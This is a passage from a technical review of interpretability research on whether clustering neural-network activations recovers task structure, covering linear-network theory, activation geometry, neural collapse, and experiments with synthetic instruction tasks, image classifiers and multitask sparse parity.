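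A network can learn a lower-level distinction before the broadest one if categories at the lower level have opposite properties, because that level can then have the largest singular values. The same equations also cover data that don't form a tree, including rings, orderings and distinctions that cut across a hierarchy, such as male and female. Format cuts across operation in the same way in the four kinds of prompt from the first section.

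Small categories may leave no trace at all. Saxe and colleagues consider a category of $K_o$ items that tend to share $K_f$ properties, hidden among $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties. Inside the category each property occurs with probability $p$, and elsewhere with a lower probability $q$. The network learns the category only if

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}>1$$

With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a first factor of 1, a category with 40 items and 40 properties passes the threshold, and one with 35 of each just misses it. By analogy, a task that is rare in the training data might not form a cluster even though its inputs have something in common.

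The theory supports the claim that distances track relatedness, but only if "related" means requiring similar outputs. Two translation prompts can have answers as different as "pain" and "maison", and a translation and a sum can both have the answer "36". A linear network would arrange these prompts by the correlations between their words and their answers. The proof therefore doesn't show that a network groups inputs by the operation they need, except where the operation is reflected in the outputs.

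### One function, many geometries

The final distances also depend on the size of the initial weights. In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, two networks that started from small random weights ended with nearly identical similarity matrices, while two that started from large random weights learned the same function but had different matrices.

The reason is a freedom that every two-layer linear network has. Take any invertible matrix $Q$, apply it after the first layer, and undo it in the second:

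$$W_2W_1x=(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x$$

The output is the same for every possible input. The hidden activation, however, changes from $h$ to $Qh$, and the squared distance between two inputs becomes

$$\lVert Qh_i-Qh_j\rVert^2=(h_i-h_j)^\top Q^\top Q\,(h_i-h_j)$$

This equals the old distance for every pair of activations only if $Q^\top Q$ is the identity, which means $Q$ only rotates or reflects the space.

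The four kinds of prompt illustrate how much other choices of $Q$ can distort distances. Suppose the hidden layer has one coordinate for the task (+1 for translation, −1 for arithmetic) and one for the format (+1 for direct questions, −1 for multiple choice). The middle column below gives the distances after stretching the format axis threefold and dividing the matching readout weights by three. The last column gives the distances after doing the same to the task axis instead.

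| Squared distance between prompts with | Original | Format axis × 3 | Task axis × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, different format | 4 | 36 | 4 |
| Different task, same format | 4 | 4 | 36 |
| Different task and format | 8 | 40 | 40 |

With two clusters, k-means would split the second network's prompts by format and the third network's by task. If each kind of prompt has many examples, the ARI against the task labels is close to 0 for the second network and exactly 1 for the third. Two prompts with the same task but different formats have a cosine similarity of −0.8 in the second network and 0.8 in the third. Yet all three networks give identical answers to every prompt, so a researcher could not tell them apart by testing their behaviour.

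Rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction would remove the effect of $Q$, apart from a rotation. All three networks would then have the distances in the first column, where task and format count equally and two-cluster k-means favors neither. In a real network, the same rescaling would also amplify directions that contain only noise. A linear probe fits its own weights to the activations, so it can recover the task from all three networks despite the stretch. But training a probe requires task labels, so the stretch still matters to a researcher who hopes to discover the groups without them.

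### Solutions with a unique similarity matrix

A further requirement on the weights can rule out the stretched versions. *Not all solutions are created equal* shows which requirements are enough. It divides the solutions that fit the training data as well as possible into four types, with later types meeting stricter conditions. In the table, $X$ contains all the training inputs.

| Solution type | What it minimises besides training error | Similarity matrix |
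|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$, the size of the overall map | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | $\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | Unique |

The least-squares condition doesn't constrain $Q$ because it applies only to the product $W_2W_1$, which $Q$ doesn't change. The last two conditions penalise each side of the hidden layer separately. Suppose that, along the format axis, the squared size of the hidden activations and the squared size of the readout weights are both 1. A threefold stretch changes them to 9 and 1/9, so their sum grows from 2 to about 9.1. Shrinking the axis by the same factor gives the same sum. The sum is smallest when the two sizes are equal, and only rotations and reflections remain free.

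The researchers tested this on 16 items in a hierarchy, with random input vectors and targets that gave each item's position in the tree. They found a general solution that solved the task perfectly even though the items' hidden activations traced the outline of an elephant. In the solution with minimum representation norm, the similarity matrix showed the hierarchy. In the solution with minimum weight norm, it showed a mixture of the hierarchy and the chance similarities between the random inputs. The two matrices agree when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the case Saxe and colleagues analysed.

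A similarity matrix can be unique and still not match the labels. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes two properties. Statistical identifiability means that repeated training gives the same representation up to a simple transformation, and structural identifiability means that this representation corresponds to a hidden component of the process that generated the data. Minimum-norm solutions have statistical identifiability. But if the correct outputs depend heavily on format, the unique similarity matrix will separate formats strongly, and every well-trained network will group multiple-choice sums with other multiple-choice questions.

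To test how this freedom affects comparisons between networks, the researchers let the weights of small linear networks drift in random walks that kept the fit to the training data perfect, and repeatedly compared pairs of networks with RSA. For least-squares solutions, the correlations fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. The correlations stayed constant when both networks had minimum-norm solutions, but networks with different types of minimum-norm solution didn't correlate perfectly even when they computed the same function. A linear decoder fitted to the activations at the start of a walk also soon failed, because the activations had changed even though the outputs hadn't.

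Performance on new data can't settle which kind of solution a network has. The paper proves that solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset include ones with almost arbitrary geometry, and the same is true of solutions that best withstand noise in the inputs. Noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2+c\right)$$

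where $P$ is the number of training examples and $c$ doesn't depend on the choice of solution. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this. A network that has to keep working when its weights are slightly wrong therefore has a reason to adopt a geometry that the task determines. Gradient descent from small weights, or an explicit penalty on large weights, may push networks the same way.

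ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs zero for negative input and passes positive input unchanged, have some of the same freedom. The researchers trained one with 1,024 hidden units from small initial weights on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and its activations grouped by digit. They then rearranged its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted digit for any training image. Transformations that preserve the outputs exactly, such as adding units that later layers ignore, could also hide the digit groups in the similarity matrix. When the researchers added noise to the weights, the networks altered by rescaling or adding units lost accuracy faster than the originals, as the linear theory would suggest. Ordinary training therefore produced a geometry that reflected the task, although the network could have classified the training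 images the same way without it.

### What similar activations guarantee about function

Since the same function can have several geometries, a low similarity score between two networks doesn't show that they work differently. The converse holds more firmly. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, state it in terms of what a limited observer could extract from the activations. Let $\mathcal V$ be a family of allowed predictors, for instance all linear ones. The usable information that activations $Z$ carry about an answer is a difference between two losses:

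$$\text{usable information}=L_{\text{without }Z}-L_{\text{with }Z}$$

Each $L$ is the lowest loss that any predictor in the family can reach when predicting the answer, the first without access to the activations and the second with it. An answer present in the activations does not count here if no predictor in the family can read it.

Two networks are functionally similar for a task if, given either network's activations, the other's add no usable information about the answer. They are representationally similar if maps in $\mathcal V$ can convert each network's activations into the other's without loss. The theorem is that if composing two maps in $\mathcal V$ always gives another map in $\mathcal V$, representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task whose answer the input determines. This holds because one can convert the first network's activations into the second's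 and then apply the second network's readout. The composed map is still in $\mathcal V$ and gives the second network's answers. The same argument works in the other direction.

The stretched networks in the table count as identical if the comparison allows general linear maps, which can undo the stretch, but as different if it allows only rotations and uniform scaling. CKA and RSA behave much like the stricter comparison. Across comparisons of fully connected networks, similarity under rotation and uniform scaling explained 94% of the variation in CKA and 91% of that in RSA.

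Almudévar and Ortega checked the theorem on 58 image models and 12,459 pairs of layers. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the probability that one model's readout could reach more than 95% of its normal accuracy using the other model's activations. Many pairs with low representational similarity also reached that accuracy. Almudévar and Ortega then compared models on a dataset with 100 fine classes that combine into 20 coarse ones. Functional similarity was at least as high for the coarse classes as for the fine ones, apart from rare exceptions, which they attribute to optimisation noise. This agrees with their proof that, under a similar closure condition, similarity on a detailed task carries over to any coarser version of it.

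The guarantee covers two representations of the same inputs, not a comparison of translation with arithmetic inside one network. It concerns which information is available, so two networks could satisfy it and still reach their answers by different steps. The experiments included no transformers.

### Activation functions and the pull of the input

In a nonlinear network, each unit's activation function affects how far the hidden layer departs from the structure of the inputs. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, compared ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends. Their simplest task had four randomly placed clusters of inputs, two labelled 0 and two labelled 1. They trained 20 networks with each function, all with one hidden layer.

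They used CKA to compare the hidden activations with the labels (target alignment) and with the inputs (input alignment). They also tested whether a classifier could recover groupings the network had never learned of the four clusters. Finally, they fitted a classifier for the label under one condition and tested it under another. With the four kinds of prompt, this would mean training a classifier to tell translation from arithmetic on direct questions, then testing it on multiple-choice questions.

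Tanh and ReLU networks both made the trained labels easy to read from their activations. In tanh networks, the activations aligned closely with the labels and their classifiers transferred well to new conditions, but training made the untrained groupings harder to read. In ReLU networks, training made these groupings easier to read and largely preserved the arrangement of the input clusters.

The cause lies in the learning rule. During training, the input weights $w$ of a hidden unit change by

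$$\Delta w=\sum_i\epsilon_i\,f'(w^\top x_i)\,x_i$$

where $f'$ is the slope of the activation function and $\epsilon_i$ combines the network's error on input $i$ with the unit's output weight. A ReLU unit has slope 1 for inputs that activate it and 0 for the rest. If it happens to respond to one cluster of a class and not the other, it learns only from the first and comes to respond to it even more. A tanh unit that already responds strongly to the first cluster has almost no slope there, so it learns more from the second, and the difference between them shrinks. When Alleman and colleagues capped ReLU so that it also levelled off at the top, the networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting ReLU to make it linear around zero had only a modest effect.

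They also varied how easily a straight boundary could separate the two classes in the input. When no straight boundary could separate them, one hidden layer was too little for either tanh or ReLU networks to match the label structure. When the classes were even slightly separable, tanh networks switched to a geometry dominated by the labels, whereas ReLU networks changed gradually and always kept strong traces of the input. More noise in the training inputs made the geometry of tanh networks more like that of ReLU networks.

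In one variant, each cluster had two yes/no labels and the network had to report both, which is the same design as the four kinds of prompt. Tanh networks again reflected the labels more closely than ReLU networks. In the ReLU networks, about half the hidden units responded mainly to a single cluster, so the activations encoded particular combinations of the two labels as well as the labels themselves. The difference between tanh and ReLU was in the same direction in networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers and in image classifiers, but its size varied.

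This result is discouraging for researchers who want to find tasks in ReLU networks. Activations that preserve the input arrangement will group prompts by vocabulary and format even when the network has learned the labels perfectly. Most current language models use smooth activation functions that, like ReLU, keep growing for positive inputs. These functions may also tend to preserve the input arrangement, but the experiments didn't include them.

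### How many tasks it takes

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, prove that a network with enough tasks must represent the variables on which those tasks depend. In their setting, each input is a series of noisy observations of a hidden point with $D$ coordinates, distorted by an unknown function. The network has $N$ yes/no tasks, each of which is to decide which side of a boundary the point lies on.

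The proof relies on the network's confidence. Suppose that, after averaging the observations, the position of the point is uncertain by 0.1. If the best estimate lies 0.1 beyond a boundary, an ideal network gives a probability of 84% that the point is on that side. At 0.2 beyond, it gives 98%. The probability therefore reveals the distance to the boundary, and the distances to two boundaries that cross are enough to locate a point in a plane. In general, the estimate of the point is

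$$\mu=(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt t}\,\Phi^{-1}(\hat Y)+b\right)$$

The rows of $C$ are the directions perpendicular to the boundaries, $b$ contains their offsets, $\sigma$ is the noise level, and $t$ is the number of observations. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts the network's probabilities $\hat Y$ back into distances.

There must be at least as many tasks as hidden dimensions ($N\ge D$), the boundaries must point in enough different directions to cover the space, and the observations must contain some noise. Without noise, an ideal network outputs a probability of 0 or 1 for every task, which reveals the side of the boundary but not the distance from it. If the output function is S-shaped, a linear decoder can read the estimate $\mu$ from the activations. The paper calls a representation disentangled only if the separate coordinates also have orthogonal directions,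 which happens only when the number of random tasks is much larger than $D$.

Vafidis and colleagues tested this in recurrent networks, which process the observations one at a time and update an internal state. For two hidden dimensions, they fitted a linear decoder on points from three quadrants and tested it on the fourth. It explained a median of 96% of the variance there, compared with 97% in the quadrants used for fitting. Decoding was poor when there were fewer tasks than dimensions. Small GPT-2-style transformers did almost perfectly as soon as $N$ reached $D$, and their decoding directions were already orthogonal. More noise during training improved generalisation to the held-out quadrant but lowered accuracy on the training tasks.

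*Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) found a similar but looser threshold for discrete categories. With 25 hidden categories and 25 tasks, two of five networks solved every task perfectly, and those two formed a symbolic representation of the categories. With 20 tasks, three of five did. With fewer than 20, no network solved every task perfectly.

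These results concern the variables behind the tasks, so they help recover task structure only indirectly. In the yes/no setting, two tasks are closely related if their boundaries point in similar directions, which a researcher could compare after recovering the hidden coordinates. But the guarantee of linear decoding holds for any invertible $Q$, so a representation can satisfy it even when one coordinate is three times as long as another. Clustering that representation would still group inputs mainly by the longer coordinate.

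### From small networks to language models

Some of the distances between a transformer's activations can also be changed without changing its function. Within an attention head, one matrix produces the vectors that the head moves between tokens, and a second matrix writes the result back. The only step between them is a weighted average of the vectors, which leaves $Q$ intact. Any invertible $Q$ can therefore go between the two matrices, so clustering those internal vectors has the same problem as in the two-layer linear network. The activations passed from layer to layer are more constrained. Most models normalise them by their overall size before each layer uses them, so stretching one direction changes what the later layers receive. The same change therefore no longer preserves the function exactly, though other weights might still compute nearly the same function with different distances.

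Nobody has proved that training takes a large language model to a solution with a unique geometry. The linear proofs assume that the network fits its training data as well as possible, and the minimum-norm results also assume that it does so with the smallest possible weights or activations. Developers commonly penalise large weights, which favours small-norm solutions, but they stop training language models well short of the best possible fit. The MNIST experiment makes it plausible that ordinary training avoids the stranger geometries, but it tested only a network with a single hidden layer and ten classes.

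Text violates the assumption of uncorrelated inputs because words from the same subject occur together. In the linear theory, when inputs are correlated, the distances between activations in a network with the smallest possible weights mix the structure of the inputs with that of the targets. Even a perfectly trained network could therefore produce a map based on topic. This risk adds to the dominance of easily computed features mentioned in the first section.

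The multi-task theorem applies to networks of any architecture, but it assumes ideal probabilities and a network that answers every question about every input. A language model usually does only one task per prompt. Vafidis and colleagues argue that the constraints from different tasks must act on the representation at the same time, which is why networks that handle one task at a time, depending on context, typically don't disentangle the variables. Predicting the next token might impose many such constraints at once, since a single prediction can depend on topic, grammar and the requested operation. It is an open question whether it imposes enough of them, and in sufficiently different directions.

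## Experiments in which the true structure is known

Theory doesn't yet settle whether training on a realistic mixture of tasks produces task structure that can be read from a network's activations. Researchers can look for this structure directly in networks trained on data they generated or relabelled themselves. Because they know the rule behind the data, careless labelling can't explain a mismatch between activation clusters and labels, but the network may still divide the task differently from the rule.

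### Synthetic instructions

Wu and Varshney trained a six-layer transformer with 23 million weights on 50 invented tasks. Each task is a lookup table with five entries, such as "a gives q" and "b gives r". Each training sequence contains an instruction followed by one entry from the table. The tables all use the same 25 symbols, but no two share an entry, so the network has to infer the task from the instruction to predict what follows "a".

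The instructions are strings generated from patterns called regular expressions. One pattern might allow "ab" or "cd" followed by any number of e's, which gives strings such as "abe" and "cdeee". Each task has one to six patterns, which stand in for different phrasings of the same request because they can use different symbols in a different order. A network that grouped sequences only by wording would therefore split many tasks into several clusters.

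Wu and Varshney also added hard examples, in which changing one symbol of an instruction changes the task. They compare this to replacing "initial" with "secondary" in an English request for the initial letter of a list. The new task accepts the same inputs but gives different outputs, so the two sequences are almost identical up to the point where the network outputs its answer.

They ran k-means on the activations at the input symbol, with $k$ set to the true number of groups, and scored the clusters on 180 training sequences and 315 validation sequences. The validation sequences came from ten tasks and contained instructions the network had not seen. The network had seen every table entry, so the validation sequences test whether it recognises a task from a new instruction, not whether it can extend a table.

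As described earlier, clusters matched tasks more closely above the embedding layer, and this happened in both sets. The scores tended to be higher in later layers and levelled off at high values. The published version shows these results as curves. In their 2024 preprint, Wu and Varshney also reported an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of over 0.9 late in training for the set with hard examples. They concluded that the network mostly separated the hard examples from the originals, which it couldn't do by grouping similar instructions. This conclusion rests on the overall score, so some hard examples could still be in the wrong cluster.

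Wording was still visible in the activations at a finer level. When Wu and Varshney used the instruction patterns as labels, the activations clustered clearly by pattern, and also by combinations of pattern and table entry. The results were similar for networks with activations of 32 and 2,048 numbers instead of 768, and across three random seeds.

Wu and Varshney also used a nearest-neighbour test, which requires neither t-SNE nor a chosen number of clusters. For each validation sequence, they found the ten closest training sequences and measured what share had the same task. That share rose sharply during training. They also predicted the output symbol from the neighbours alone, and these predictions became accurate too, especially in later layers. Sequences with new instructions therefore landed close to familiar sequences of the same task.

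For the first few epochs (passes through the training data), the network got almost no answers right, although its training loss was already falling. Accuracy then rose abruptly. Wu and Varshney suggest that the network first learned to identify the tasks and only then to carry them out. In the later layers, the correlation between clustering and accuracy over training was above 0.6. This is weak evidence for their account, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. The clusters stayed clear, and even improved, long after validation accuracy peaked.

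Wu and Varshney used this separation to replace the outputs of a few "toxic" tasks with less damage to the others. Retraining the whole network on the new outputs lowered accuracy on the other tasks by 21 percentage points. When they instead froze the network and trained a linear switch on the last layer's activations to send only the toxic tasks to a new output layer, the drop was 8.7 points. Training the switch required task labels, so the experiment shows that the tasks were easy to separate, but not that they could be found without labels.

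### Distances between the invented tasks

These results support the claim that inputs of one task group together, but they don't show that the distances between groups track how related the tasks are. Wu and Varshney filled the tables at random, so apart from the hard examples, no two tasks are more closely related than any other two, and there are no true distances to recover. The F1 score, ARI and AMI couldn't have detected such distances either, because they don't depend on how far apart the clusters are.

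Wu and Varshney came closer to testing relatedness in an additional experiment. They made families of similar tasks whose tables share three entries, and gave each task its own instruction patterns. Sequences of the same task formed small clusters and sequences of the same family formed larger ones, so the network placed related tasks nearer to each other than to unrelated ones.

That is encouraging, but the design has only two degrees of relatedness, so it can't show whether tasks that share four entries would be closer than tasks that share two. The result could also have a simpler explanation. A shared entry means the same input symbol is followed by the same output symbol, and the activation is recorded at the input symbol, just before the output. Two tasks could be close merely because many of their sequences contain the same symbol and need the same answer. Tasks that share a rule but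 no answers would be a better test.

### The same analysis on pretrained models

Wu and Varshney repeated the clustering on five pretrained language models, using English prompts. They started with 16 simple tasks, such as translating a word from French or naming a country's capital, and had ChatGPT rewrite each task's description in 50 ways. They paired these instructions with ten single-word examples per task. Their "task" scores refer to three categories into which they grouped the 16 tasks, namely translation, linguistic tasks such as forming plurals, and knowledge. Each of the 16 tasks had one original description, so their scores for "instruction distributions" are in effect scores for the individual tasks.

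| Model | ARI for three categories | ARI for 16 tasks | ARI for task and example word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.872 | 0.438 | 0.903 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.855 | 0.381 | 0.893 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Instruct | 0.756 | 0.339 | 0.890 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.697 | 0.485 | 0.345 |
| Instruct-GPT-J-6B | 0.749 | 0.290 | 0.084 |

LLaMA-7B's high ARI of 0.872 measures agreement with three broad categories. For the 16 individual tasks, the ARI was only 0.438. This comparison slightly favors the categories because Wu and Varshney chose the layer that scored best on them, and another layer might separate the tasks better.

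The example words may explain some of the pattern. The activation comes from the word that the instruction applies to, and all rewordings of an instruction share the same ten words. A LLaMA model could therefore score about 0.9 in the last column by representing the word itself clearly. The words also give clues to the category, since most knowledge prompts end in the name of a place or person, while linguistic prompts end in ordinary English adjectives, nouns and verbs. Wu and Varshney don't report the input embeddings' score for these models, so we can't tell how much of the 0.872 the words alone would produce.

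### Why fine structure should disappear from a classifier

In a second kind of experiment, researchers hide part of the known structure from the network by merging several image classes under one label. They train the network on the merged labels, then try to recover the original classes from its activations. These classes aren't separate tasks in the ordinary sense, because every image with the same merged label needs the same answer. The setup resembles the earlier example of a network that uses one procedure for small sums and another for large ones, in that researchers are looking for finer groups among inputs that share a label.

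There is a well-known reason to expect that they don't. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020 that if training continues after a classifier makes no more training errors, its last-layer activations settle into a very simple pattern, which they called neural collapse. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, describe two parts of it that matter here. First, the spread within each class vanishes compared with the spread between classes. With $C$ classes,

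$$\mathrm{NC}_1=\frac{1}{C}\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\bigr)\;\to\;0$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the average covariance within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, and $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. Second, once the overall mean is subtracted, the class means all have the same length, and any two of them have the same cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mu_a-\bar\mu,\;\mu_b-\bar\mu)\;\to\;-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

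For five classes this is −0.25.

Under full collapse, all the images with one label would share a single point in the last layer, so no clustering could divide them further. All the labels would also be equally far apart, so the distances between them would contain no information about which ones are related. A network trained to label dogs, cats and trucks would place dogs as far from cats as from trucks.

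Mathematical explanations of collapse treat each last-layer activation as a variable that training can set to any value, so the result depends only on the labels, not the images. Yang and colleagues suspected that these explanations are incomplete.

### Fine classes in a collapsed network

Yang and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They merged the classes into five arbitrary pairs: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on the five merged labels until it made no errors on the training images, and confirmed that both parts of neural collapse occurred.

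Each of the five groups nevertheless contained two clear clusters, one for each original class. To measure how much class information survived, Yang and colleagues reduced the activations to two dimensions with t-SNE and used k-means to split each group in two. They then trained a linear classifier on the original activations, using the ten clusters as labels, and tested it on new images. Its accuracy on the ten original classes was over 93%, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained with all ten labels. A network that predicted the five merged labels perfectly and then guessed between the two classes within each group would get 50%.

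Collapse makes the variation within a merged class small but not necessarily random, so the clusters can survive it. Suppose the activations lie on a line, with one merged class centred at −5 and another at +5. Each contains two original classes whose centres are 0.2 apart, and the activations for each original class scatter around its centre with a standard deviation of 0.02. The variance within a merged class is about 0.04% of the variance between the merged classes, so a plot of all the data would show two dots. But the gap between the two original classes is ten times the scatter, so clustering one merged class by itself will separate them.

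Early in training, the activations within each original class moved closer together. The two classes with the same label later moved towards each other, but they were still separate after 1,000 epochs.

Yang and colleagues also ran the experiment in the other direction, splitting each class at random into two labels. Collapse predicts 20 equally spaced groups, but early in training the activations formed ten. At the end of training, the two halves of each original class were still closer to each other than to the rest. This is modest evidence that distances can track relatedness even when the training labels treat all classes as equally different.

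Recovery was less complete when the merged classes resembled each other. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 natural superclasses. A network trained on the superclasses mixed crabs with lobsters and bicycles with motorcycles, but kept bicycles and motorcycles apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When Yang and colleagues grouped the 100 classes at random instead, the network separated the classes much better.

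### Natural categories on a larger scale

Nguyen and Kornblith's *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) is a more systematic study using BREEDS, a set of hierarchies built from the photograph collection ImageNet. In their version, each superclass, such as "bird" or "furniture", has four subclasses. They trained classifiers on the superclasses and then clustered the activations of held-out images within each superclass. They mainly used Ward linkage, a form of hierarchical clustering in which each merge increases the squared distances within clusters as little as possible.

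An initial comparison used the layer before the output in VGG-16, an older type of image classifier. With four clusters for four subclasses, the purity was between 0.36 and 0.38 on all three datasets, and k-means did about equally well. These scores are low, since ImageNet's standard validation set has 50 images per class, and randomly dividing 200 such images into four equal clusters would give a purity of about 0.31. Single linkage scored about 0.27, as it would if nearly every image were in one cluster.

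Nguyen and Kornblith then reassigned the subclasses to superclasses at random and trained new networks, which greatly increased the AMI between clusters and subclasses. They suggest that the network can recognise a natural superclass from features that its members share, such as feathers for birds. If a label covers four unrelated kinds of object, the easiest solution may be to learn separate features for each.

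Other training choices had smaller or more local effects:

| Change | Effect on subclass clustering |
|---|---|
| Random superclasses instead of natural ones | Much better in VGG-16 and ResNet-50, especially in late layers |
| Squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy loss | About the same in most layers, worse in the last few |
| Batch normalisation added to VGG-16 | Better in the middle layers, with no higher peak |
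| Vision transformer instead of ResNet-50 | Lower peak |

The result for vision transformers is hard to interpret because the network was also a worse classifier. On one of the natural hierarchies, it identified 81.3% of superclasses correctly, compared with 92.2% for ResNet-50. Its weaker clusters might reflect poorer training on a fairly small dataset rather than the architecture.

The accuracy of a linear probe rose almost steadily with depth, whereas the quality of the clusters went up and down between neighbouring layers, so a probe would have given a different indication of which layers separate the subclasses. The best layer for clustering was at the end of the network in ResNet-50, but was the first of three fully connected layers in VGG-16.

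This last detail may help explain an exception in Yang and colleagues' results. They found fine structure in ResNet and DenseNet, but not in VGG-18, where the two subclasses under each label were mixed from early in training. They examined only the last hidden layer, so VGG networks might keep the subclasses apart in an earlier layer and merge them before the end. However, the two studies used different images and slightly different networks.

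Nguyen and Kornblith compared three networks trained on the same data from different random weights. The networks had nearly identical AMI scores at each layer but assigned the images to quite different clusters, and the ARI between two runs was low for most layers. Each network's clusters matched the subclasses slightly but otherwise had little in common with the other networks' clusters. The exception was the late layers of networks trained on random superclasses, where the clusters agreed closely both between runs and with the subclasses. A weak match with the labels therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence that the clusters partly reflect a stable structure shared by all such networks.

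### Learned or inherited from the images

The recovered classes might not reflect anything the network learned. Airplanes usually appear against blue sky and dogs don't, so any mapping that keeps similar images together would partly separate the two. Neither study reports the obvious control, an untrained network with the same architecture.

The experiment with random superclasses kept the same images and changed only the labels, but it does not settle the question, because random superclasses also make the clustering problem easier. Within a random superclass, the algorithm might have to separate a bird from a sofa, which would be easier, even from raw pixels, than separating birds from other birds within a natural superclass. A fairer test would train one network on natural superclasses and another on random ones, then have both separate the same four subclasses.

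The theorem that Yang and colleagues prove has a similar limitation. Their network has one hidden layer, and the data form four clusters, two for each label. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ come from one cluster and $x_3$ comes from another cluster with the same label, then with high probability training leads to

$$\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert\;\ll\;\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_3)\rVert$$

When a hidden unit happens to respond positively to a cluster at the start of training, that response grows stronger, while a negative response stays small. A unit that starts with a positive response to one cluster and a negative response to the other therefore ends up detecting only the first. But the proof assumes that the centres of the clusters are already much further apart than the typical distance between two inputs in the same cluster. So it shows that training keeps and sharpens a separation already present in the inputs,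 but not that training can create one.

Networks can also form such clusters without labels. Nguyen and Kornblith tested a ResNet-50 trained with BYOL, a method that learns from unlabelled images. On four other image collections, its clusters matched the true classes better than those of networks trained on the smaller labelled datasets. This isn't a fair comparison of the training methods, because the BYOL network had seen far more images.

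Still, several results point to learning of some kind. Random superclasses improved the clusters most in the late layers, where training has changed the representations of the images most. Clustering also reached 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, as good as training with the real labels, which is more than one would expect from backgrounds and colours. VGG-18's failure shows that not every trained network preserves the similarity between images. *Intraclass clustering* (2021) treats the separation as an ability that networks develop during training, and proposes measuring it through the individual units that best distinguish each subclass from the rest of its superclass.

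Most plausibly, the networks learned features that separate the classes, and differences between the images, not the labels, determined which classes they separated. A cluster in a map of tasks can therefore correspond to a distinctive kind of input even if the network doesn't need to distinguish that input from others to answer correctly. Two sets of prompts for the same task could form separate clusters because they look different. An intervention would be needed to find out whether the network also processes them differently.

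### Parity puzzles with a known tree

Multitask sparse parity removes most of the natural similarity that photographs and English prompts always have to some degree. Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark introduced it in 2023 in their work on grouping skills by gradients. Each input is a string of bits. The first few are control bits, exactly one of which is 1, and its position selects the subtask. The rest are random task bits. Each subtask has its own small set of task-bit positions, and the correct answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits at those positions are 1, and 0 otherwise.

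Suppose there are three subtasks, which check positions 1 and 4, positions 2 and 3, and positions 5 and 6:

| Control bits | Task bits | Positions to check | Bits found | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101101 | 1, 4 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 101101 | 2, 3 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 001 | 101101 | 5, 6 | 0, 1 | 1 |

The task bits are identical in all three rows, so only the control bits indicate the subtask. They account for little of the difference between whole inputs. With 64 random task bits, two inputs for the same subtask differ in 32 places on average and two inputs for different subtasks in 34, with a standard deviation of 4. Clustering the raw strings would therefore find almost nothing. The activations would form clear clusters only if the network gave the control bits much more weight.

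In this basic version, the subtasks are independent, so there is no relatedness to recover. *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)* proposes several ways to add some:

- Build each subtask from a sequence of small logical operations, choosing one of two options at each step. A code such as 011 then names a subtask, and the distance between two subtasks is the number of places in which their codes differ.
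- Let the two options at each step depend on the earlier choices, so that the subtasks form a tree. Subtasks 01101 and 01111 then share their first three steps and nothing after that.
- Have each subtask compute two parities and output 1 only if both are 1. Two subtasks are related if they have one of the parities in common.
- Keep simple parities but let their sets of positions overlap, and use the size of the overlap as the similarity.

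With two steps, the first proposal gives four subtasks arranged like the four kinds of prompt in the first section. No tree can represent this arrangement, so the experiment could test whether a method finds trees only because it always outputs them.

Two parity subtasks can share most of the bits they check without having similar answers. For example, the parity of positions 1, 2 and 3 agrees with the parity of positions 1, 2 and 4 exactly half the time, as often as two unrelated parities do. If a network's activations for two such subtasks are close, the closeness can't come from similar outputs, which organise the linear networks in the theory of Saxe and colleagues.

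Michaud and colleagues added a different kind of relation in their compositional version, the artificial puzzle from the first section. Each subtask has its own positions, but several control bits can be 1 at once, and the answer is then the parity of the bits at all the selected positions. In the small example, the control bits 110 select positions 1, 4, 2 and 3. Three of the bits at those positions are 1, so the answer is 1.

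The main experiment had four simple subtasks, each the parity of four positions, and one combined puzzle, the parity of all 16. Networks learned the simple subtasks first and did not learn the combined puzzle without them. One explanation is that the first hidden layer computes the four simple parities and the second combines them, so the network never has to learn a 16-bit parity directly. Networks with two hidden layers did learn the combined puzzle faster, and more of them succeeded (27 of 40, compared with 19 of 40 with one hidden layer).

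But that explanation can't be complete, because networks with a single hidden layer also benefited from practising the simple subtasks, and they have no second hidden layer in which to combine the simple parities. The rule that generated the data is hierarchical, but the network doesn't necessarily compute the answer in the same steps.

The unlearning experiments by Michaud and colleagues, described in the first section, showed that the same neurons are often used for two separate families of these puzzles. Activations for the two families could still form separate clusters, because two tasks can use all the same neurons but produce different patterns of activation across them.

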